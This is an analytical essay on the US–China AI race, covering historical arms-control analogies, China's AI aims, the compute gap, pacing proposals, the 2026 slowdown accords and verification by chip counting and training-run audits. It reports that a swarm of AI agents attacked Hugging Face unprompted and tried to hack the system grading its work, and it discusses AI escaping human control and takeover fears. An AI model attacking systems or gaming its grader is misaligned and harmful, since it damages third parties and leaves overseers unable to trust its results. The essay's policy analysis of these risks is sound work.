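By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and their delivery systems. But Leitenberg reports that its stockpiles still contained only older, genetically unmodified strains. Its weapons were spray tanks and small bombs for aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, except for Alaska. Europe and China would have been the likely targets. He found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile.

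A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet Union gave up deterrence by hiding the programme, hoping instead for surprise. Former Soviet scientists thought the weapons might have been meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear war, among whom an epidemic could hinder recovery. In a long war in Europe, a surprise attack could have been very damaging, because NATO countries were poorly prepared for one. But the Soviet Union never fought that war, and in peacetime it could not use a secret arsenal to frighten or influence anyone.

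The United States, meanwhile, noticed no loss from its restraint. When it learned of the violation, it demanded that the programme stop but did not rebuild its own. Premise 4 was therefore false for the United States in this case, and the advice to build the weapon first would have been poor. But the prediction that somebody will build it came true, since laboratories elsewhere developed genetically engineered weapons despite one country's restraint.

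American restraint might have slowed the Soviet programme if it had come earlier. According to Leitenberg, almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the old American programme. The US Defense Department had also carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets, which the Soviet Union apparently copied.

### Where superintelligence differs

Truman's advisers feared what governments would do with the hydrogen bomb, whereas people who fear a loss of control think that merely building a superintelligence could be disastrous. A country that built the bomb alone faced little danger of this kind, because the bomb couldn't act against its owner. The temptation to race was therefore stronger than it should be for a technology that might destroy the winner. This makes Truman's choice weak evidence that governments would race towards a technology they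 believed to be uncontrollable.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison. Nixon said he stopped the US program because he feared uncontrollable consequences. Soviet officials knew the same danger from experience but carried on. In 1937, a Soviet researcher working on a plague vaccine unknowingly carried the disease to Moscow, where he and two others died. Officials then moved the institute to an island and continued the work. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus from an open-air Soviet weapons test infected a scientist on a passing research ship, and the outbreak killed several people ashore. A shared danger restrains a government only if it takes the danger seriously and doubts that precautions are enough.

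Nuclear tests were also unusually easy to detect. Fermi and Rabi's proposal did not need inspectors because a country had to set off an enormous explosion to find out whether its design worked. A company can train and test an AI system inside a building without producing any such signal. AI is more like the Soviet biological programme, which looked like ordinary industry from outside, although inspectors may be able to measure the computing power that AI needs.

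The 1949 committee proposed telling the public that the Super had no known or foreseen use outside war. Advanced AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage of its development. A government that pauses AI gives up medicines and economic growth as well as a weapon, and it has to restrain private companies rather than cancel a project of its own. Military and civilian motives can also combine, as when Ovchinnikov used a foreign threat to get funding for science he wanted anyway.

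In both cases, the United States could also accept a rival getting ahead because it had another weapon that would deter an attack. Atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up on the Super, and its nuclear arsenal made germ weapons unnecessary. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a country that paused could rely on the same protection. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would defeat deterrence, the country would lack that protection, and York's estimate and Nixon's success would give it little reason to think a pause was safe.

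## What China is building and how far behind it is

A country that pauses without such protection has to judge what its rival will do during the pause. Premise 3 is that China would keep going regardless of what the United States did. But "China" covers a government, competing companies and many researchers, and they don't all want the same thing.

### What the government wants

The Chinese government calls its main AI policy "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen experts about China's aims. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, said that Chinese leaders now care more about AI than about any other technology, but that Xi Jinping values it for what it can do across a huge number of industries. Americans tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is close, but Sheehan thinks China's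 leaders look at the same results without AGI in mind.

AGI has still entered China's official plans. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that when Beijing used the same Chinese term in 2017, it could safely be read as "general-purpose AI". It can't be read that way in the new plan, which lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who has his own theory of how to reach AGI, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi.

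Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will matter more than everything else. The plan's executive summary leaves AGI out, and the government's 2026 AI agenda prioritizes concrete targets for putting AI to use. Qian contrasts the Chinese pursuit of AGI with a secretive Manhattan Project, describing it as a bottom-up movement in which scientists present their projects in the language of AI+ to win support.

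An article in The Wire China argues that Beijing's focus on applications doesn't mean China isn't pursuing AGI. This is right, since a government can spread today's AI through its factories while also funding the development of something stronger. According to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating in May 2026 to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, the Chinese company most closely associated with AGI. It would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models. The deal would be at most weak evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI, though, because a chip fund may simply want a large customer for Chinese chips.

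### What companies and researchers want

Eddie Wu of Alibaba has gone well beyond the official plans. The American Enterprise Institute cited his roadmap and $53 billion of investment against a ban. According to Qian, Wu thinks AI can't improve itself indefinitely on existing data, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. He expects AI to reach superintelligence by collecting new data as it moves into the physical world, building its own training systems and redesigning its own models, until it surpasses the intelligence it learned from.

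Wu's ambition is evidence for premise 3, but the sum is less impressive than it sounds, because it is about what American companies spend on data centres and chips in four weeks. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so much of what it builds would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived.

Other companies say similar things. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This matters for the inevitability argument because a company that expects AI only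 to equal its best engineers will prepare for a very good product and may never ask whether it could lose control of it.

Many Chinese researchers expect a slower route than Silicon Valley does. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes developers first building a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then giving it hands and feet, and then feeding the results of its actions back into its training. Each round of this feedback takes far longer with robots than with software. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this kind of "embodied" AI in China in the 1980s, considers interaction with the physical world the last of three stages.

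Qian observes that this theory suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and the chip shortage may have helped produce the theory. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' different direction to both industry constraints and government policy. If chips became plentiful, the preference for robots might not last.

The companies' public statements also give an incomplete picture of their work. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that fed its own experience back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian thinks most technical readers would describe both as attempts at recursive self-improvement, though neither organisation used the term. Companies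 have a financial reason to automate their own research even if they have no theory of superintelligence.

Premise 3 is close to true of Chinese companies, in the sense that they would keep improving their models if American companies slowed down. The evidence that it is true of the Chinese government is much weaker. The government wants strong AI and tolerates companies that want AGI, but it hasn't visibly decided to reach superintelligence first. It could still decide to, and would have an obvious reason if officials believed the Americans were about to get there.

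### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs quotes, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) republished the first part, including the warning, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

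If China's leaders believe this, they have a reason to prefer a mutual pause to winning alone. That preference separates a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma. The essay doesn't establish that they believe it. The warning is one sentence long and follows remarks on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the piece as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

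Qing Yuan's recommendations are also much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan calls for safety limits that nobody may cross and for AI to remain under human control, but also for industry to have room to experiment, and never proposes slowing down. The essay suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such agreements could build trust, but they would not directly address superintelligence.

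Others have raised similar concerns. In January, Peng and Zeng (彭飞 and 曾毅, 2026) discussed why the world was paying attention to superintelligence in the *People's Daily* article *为何全球关注超级人工智能*. Zeng heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. In September, the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework names loss of control as a risk, as the French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe told The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026) in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*.

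Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks Beijing takes many risks of AI more seriously than Washington does. But self-improving AI doesn't look imminent in China, so as he describes the Chinese position, Americans who fear what they are building can slow down, and China has no need to. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies similarly expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and plan to use the solutions. This gives China a reason to let the United States slow down first, but it doesn't show what China would do once it caught up.

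### The gap in models and in chips

*America and China*, a November 2026 Freedom Frequency article by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, puts leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap can look smaller from China. Zhou (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, ranked fourth of the 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Both Chinese companies let anyone download their models and charge a fraction of what American companies charge for comparable ones.

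Zhou concludes that the gap keeps narrowing. But early in 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a summit in China that the gap "may not have narrowed", despite the excitement about Chinese open models, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. As the founder of a Chinese AI company, he had more reason than most to say that it had. Public rankings also leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

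The gap in computing power is much larger. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at 77% and China's at 12%, or a little over six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from late 2025, put the ratio at ten to one. In autumn 2026, the research organisation Forethought estimated it at nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. Some disagreement is expected because no one can count smuggled chips exactly, but all four estimates show a large American lead.

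China can't close that gap quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025), the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and the chips perform worse. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has ever made. Chinese chips are still good enough to train large models. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reported in July 2026 that the delivery company Meituan had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. It also corrected claims that DeepSeek and Zhipu had already trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips.

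The shortage of electricity may help China. Zhou reports that many in the industry think power supplies now limit the growth of AI more than chips do. China has been adding generating capacity faster than the United States has, but AI companies can't use that power without chips.

### Forethought's argument that slowing is affordable

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines how much it would harm national security. Pacing means holding frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while companies continue to deploy the AI they have. Parrack argues that the United States can pace without unacceptable harm to its security, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research.

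The argument begins with the delays that going fast can cause. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might lose no time. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, and Parrack thinks a lead isn't real if China could steal it overnight.

The next step turns compute into research speed. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments side by side and use more AI systems as researchers. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Some research has to happen in sequence, however, so Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' AI is equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship holds at other levels, an American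 laboratory that used less of its compute for research would get these speeds:

| Share of present research compute | Compute relative to the Chinese rival | Research speed relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 14% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The American laboratory could therefore put 43% of its research compute into safety and security and still do research faster than its rival, or put in 71% and keep pace. It could also halt research completely for a short time. A six-month halt would shorten its lead by six months, which the laboratory would regain in a little under seven months at 1.9 times the rival's speed.

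Parrack's last step is that with nine times the compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units against 0.5, where China's total is 1). This assumes that the American research is done only once. If three competing American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 15.

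The argument faces three objections, all of which Parrack raises.

**China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** Parrack replies that even if China put half its compute into research, each leading American company could match it with a small fraction of its own. But if the leading Chinese laboratory has less than a seventh of the country's total, a national project with half the total would have more compute than any single American company. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues for this reason that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. It also expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continued, in which case pooling would help China less. The American government could pool compute too, but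 it would first have to overcome the companies' rivalry, which is the difficulty with premise 6.

**Export controls might fail while the United States slows down.** This is the more serious problem, because the argument depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If the national ratio fell from nine to two, and the ratio between leading laboratories fell in proportion, the American laboratory would have about 0.8 times its Chinese rival's compute and do research more slowly even at full effort. Parrack thinks the United States can work to reduce the strategic risks of pacing. In this case, that would mean enforcing the controls before relying on them.

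**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Parrack's reply is that having nine times as many AI workers would give the United States several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That helps if the two sides' systems are roughly equal, but it may not help against a system that has become far more capable through an intelligence explosion, so anyone who accepts premise 2 in its strongest form will find this reply weak. But a country with more compute is also less likely to fall behind.

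If American laboratories do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should grow by nearly 11 months every year. But it has stayed well under a year, and some observers think it is shrinking. Either compute speeds up research less than Parrack estimates, or Chinese laboratories get much of their progress from sources other than their own research.

### Following closely

Chinese laboratories can distil American models, obtain secrets from spies or from researchers who return home, and read what American companies publish. Even without details, it helps to know which approaches work, much as Soviet physicists learned from the Mike test that a better hydrogen bomb was possible. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, add smuggled chips, training environments that Chinese companies buy, and the help Chinese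 researchers get from American models in their daily work. They single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and would be comparatively easy to stop.

According to Astral Codex Ten, some observers think China is following a "fast follow" strategy. It would spend about ten years catching up on chips, meanwhile accept a lag of one or two years in models, and try to win by using AI in robots, drones and factories. The strategy makes little sense for a country that expects a sudden jump to superintelligence, since a rival could make the jump while China was still behind. This is some evidence that, in 2025, China's leaders did not expect such a jump.

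Parrack's figures give a rough idea of how much Chinese laboratories gain from following American ones. If they do their own research at just over half the American speed but stay the same distance behind, nearly half of their progress must come from the leader. This is an inference from an uncertain estimate, but *America First*, an essay that draws on a similar rough breakdown by the researcher Gavin Leech, also calls it very plausible that slowing American AI would slow open models elsewhere. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that domestic regulation in the United States would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

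Chinese laboratories can catch up with American ones by copying, but to overtake them they would have to rely on their own research. Suppose American laboratories cut their research compute to 29% of its current level, enough to slow them to the speed Chinese laboratories can manage without copying. The Chinese laboratories would catch up by copying, and both countries would then advance at about half of today's American pace. A system that is four years away at the present pace would take between seven and eight years. In this example China presses on throughout, as premise 3 predicts, and the American cut still delays superintelligence by more than three years.

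The Americans would give up their lead in that example, and many in Washington would consider that too great a loss. Better security would reduce the loss, because a follower that couldn't copy would take longer to catch up. *America First* points out that American companies could also withhold their best models from customers without slowing their own research. That would make distillation harder, but it would also hide the companies' progress, and Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

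The delay would shrink as China's own capabilities improved. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer want people to ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, rather than how many months behind Chinese models are now. A Chinese laboratory that is six months behind because it copies well is much less able to make progress alone than one that reached the same level through its own work, and the public rankings don't show the difference.

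### Export controls and distrust

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China protect the advantage that makes Parrack's plan feasible. Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed large sales of advanced chips. The essay estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. Those laws mostly required disclosure and testing, and a cap on research would reduce the advantage far more. If these figures are even roughly right, people who oppose such laws because of China but support selling it chips have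 their priorities backwards.

The chip controls have gaps. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) says that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in foreign data centres, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. According to Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, American-equipped data centres around the world also help Chinese models spread.

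Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies and so has a commercial interest, wants tighter controls and action against distillation. In a 2026 paper, it describes two scenarios for 2028. It thinks the United States is more likely to engage China successfully on AI safety in the one where America has kept its compute advantage.

Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* argues that the controls have the opposite effect. Qing complains that "individual countries" have imposed round after round of unilateral export controls and treat everything in AI as a security matter, and blames this for declining trust between the great powers and the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessments. The complaint is self-serving, because China would like the chips whether or not it wanted an agreement. But a Chinese official who sees the United States restricting chips to stay ahead could still reasonably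 suspect that a proposed pause has the same purpose, and in a trust dilemma that suspicion can be enough to prevent a pause. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins, which is unlikely to reassure China.

The United States could offer China more chips in return for limits on AI, but doing so would reduce the advantage that lets it slow down safely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as caught between that kind of bargain and strict enforcement, and says a middle path is more likely than either. A middle path could be worse than both if enough chips reached China to shrink the American lead while the remaining controls still gave Beijing a reason to distrust the talks.

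## The attempts of 2026 to slow down and how a limit could be enforced

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down and proposed that China eventually do the same. The responses over the next three months tested the inevitability argument's premises that nobody could check and enforce an agreement (premise 5) and that each state acts as one player (premise 6).

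### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

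He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models were then so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three parts, which he calls embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to admitting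 them whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. He warned that some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified.

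The plan would not stop companies from training new models. Under the plan, American companies should slow down only by an amount "limited by the lead" they hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a condition that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed by more, Amodei argued, those projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps enable China to dominate democracies militarily.

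This condition makes the plan hard to carry out. Dan Wang estimated the American lead at six to nine months, and Amodei wants a delay of a year or two. Suppose the lead is nine months and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at today's pace. The lead would be gone after 18 months, and American progress would have been delayed by only nine. But Chinese companies copy a good deal from American ones, so they might slow down too. If they fell to three quarters of today's pace, the lead would last three years and the delay would be 18 months. The delay Amodei wants is therefore possible without an agreement only if Chinese companies depend heavily on American work.

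A longer lead would also give more time. In the same essay that asked for China's cooperation, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also asked it to act against smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had taken the same position four months earlier.

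### Support from competitors

The essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) gives a timeline of what followed on 12 September. An hour after the essay came out, Elon Musk, who had deliberately stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

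White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators too, but he wanted companies to spread the benefits of AI faster and did not want a handful of organisations to control it.

Companies' support for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that competition forces everyone to race, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also support one. An executive could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still plan to go at full speed.

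We could learn more from actions that require a company to give something up. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But by the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that hosts embedded evaluators gives up some secrecy, but it doesn't have to slow down. Mok doesn't dismiss the executives' fears but points out that they also had large competitive, financial and political interests in what they said.

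### The objection that slowing helps China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the freely downloadable model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hinder both. China already leads in downloadable models. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries were coming to depend on Chinese technology. Leavy thinks a system of inspections, tests and recalls would suit a company that keeps control of its models but not one that gives them away, since nobody can recall a file from millions of computers.

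The point about recalls is fair, and it doesn't depend on anybody reaching superintelligence. But Leavy's two ways of winning conflict. An American company that released its best model for public download would give it to Chinese laboratories the same day, and would lose much of the lead it needed to reach superintelligence first. In the race to superintelligence, Amodei's plan already limits the slowdown to the size of the lead. Leavy's objection to the plan holds only if the lead is smaller than Amodei thinks, or if nobody can measure it well enough to know when to speed up again.

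Shultz objects that the essay inflames relations with the country whose help the United States most needs, and that Amodei implied without evidence that people in China did not care about losing control of AI. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and two months later the *Qiushi* essay warned of a threat to human survival. But White reports that Chen was worried about threats to the Party. A government can fear cyberattacks and hostile information without fearing superintelligence.

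### China's answer

China's foreign ministry gave the official reply on 14 September, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said everyone should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). White took this to mean that China had no plans to slow down, but in the quoted remarks Guo neither accepted a slowdown nor ruled one out.

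Stan attributes a harsher reply to the commerce ministry, which supposedly called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. That appears to be a mistake. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry using almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. The ministry was answering American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, and it called distillation a normal commercial practice. The remark does show how bad relations already were.

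Chinese researchers responded to the proposal in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, observed that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation but was openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

Xiang's complaint matters for premise 3, the claim that China would press on whatever the United States did. Amodei offered China a slowdown in which the United States would stay ahead and keep restricting China's chips, not a pause on equal terms. Chinese leaders might consider that little better than being left behind. Refusing it would show that they disliked those terms, but not that they would refuse an equal pause, which nobody had offered them.

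### The Washington summit and the accord

Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, with AI governance among the expected topics. Afterwards, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his second essay.

A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other, the first government could explain that it had not ordered the attack. Reports of accidents might also persuade both governments that the danger was real, which would make them more willing to pause. But each government would choose what to report, usually after something had gone wrong, so neither could rely on the hotline to learn how fast the other was developing AI.

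Five days after the planned meeting, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

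- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** also checks the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

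The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Because it sets no limit on speed, it would not slow the race under Gan's model.

The accord is also weak on verification. The reports go to the company's own board, so a competitor learns nothing that would justify slowing down, and the Chinese government learns even less. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the rival itself has to see what a developer is doing. A well-run audit could therefore catch a badly behaved model without building any trust between companies.

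Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start" and that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. On the day the companies signed it, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

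### Trump's statements

Trump's own words and actions in September 2026 pointed in both directions.

| Open to limits | Against limits |
|---|---|
| He signed an accord that calls for controls and outside audits. | He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and played down calls for the government to slow AI. |
| He called the accord "morally binding". | He said that AI companies should police themselves. |
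| The text he signed leaves room for future laws. | He vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. |

These positions conflict less than they first appear to, because everything in the left column is compatible with racing. A company can audit its models and still develop them as fast as it likes. Trump was willing to ask for safety measures that did not slow the United States, but he had not said in September that he would accept a slowdown for the sake of safety.

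### Amodei's second essay and Shenzhen

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The legislation would also pace development in general and prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was taking what Amodei called first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

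The second essay also defends Anthropic's decision to take part in the race. Amodei argues that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition can reward caution in this way, but it works best for practices that attract staff without slowing the company much. He also admits that a company has the most influence when it is in the lead, which also accelerates the field.

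He still described a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 7 December he was willing to support a pause if it was a global freeze that included China and that others could verify. Such a freeze would address his fear of authoritarian states getting ahead, though it would still delay the benefits. His condition also makes premise 5 decisive, since the head of a leading company says he would stop if someone could check that everybody else had.

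The November meeting in Shenzhen introduced the phrase "minimum guardrails" to diplomacy. These guardrails could cover dangers that neither government wants, without limiting the race. Shultz reports that Amodei had told CBS News the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Such a treaty would be valuable, but it would show little about whether either country would accept a limit on speed, because neither would give up its position by signing.

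| Step | Who checks it | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | The evaluators | None |
| OpenAI promises to do the same | The evaluators, once they have access | None |
| The United States and China plan an incident hotline | Each government decides what to report | None |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | Their auditors and boards | None |

None of these steps is a law or a treaty, so no regulator could use them to make a company slow down. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation.

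The events of these months counted against premise 6. The companies wanted the government to coordinate a slowdown, and the government told them to police themselves. The American government could still order a slowdown by law, which would not require six competitors to trust one another. It chose not to, and many of the reasons people gave for that choice concerned China.

### What inspectors could check

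A government that wanted to limit AI would first have to decide what to measure. It could cap the number of chips in one place, the amount of computing used to train a model, or the share of computing used for research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with agreements on such limits. Most proposals rely on advanced AI's need for many specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

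**Counting chips** would begin at the factories. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the production line, track its sale, and visit the owner later to check that they still had it. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, since American records don't cover chips made by China's SMIC.

A register that started today would miss chips whose owners are already unknown. Some $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reportedly reached China. If each cost $40,000, that would be 250,000 chips, two and a half times the number used in the largest training runs that CSIS described. They are probably spread among many buyers, but a government could gather them in one place. Better algorithms would make the problem worse because a secret project would need fewer chips.

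**Inspecting data centres** would show what the chips were doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while small groups of chips working separately can answer customers' questions. Inspectors could therefore check how the chips are connected, or restrict those connections. They could also ask a company to keep a record of each training run, then repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of the calculations on a computer they trusted. If the results didn't match the record, the record would be false.

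Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the work. If 5% of the stretches were false, a random sample of 30 would have a 79% chance of exposing at least one, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. The company could keep its model on its own premises if both sides trusted the computer that made the comparison. But the method tests only the records that a company hands over, so it would not reveal a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

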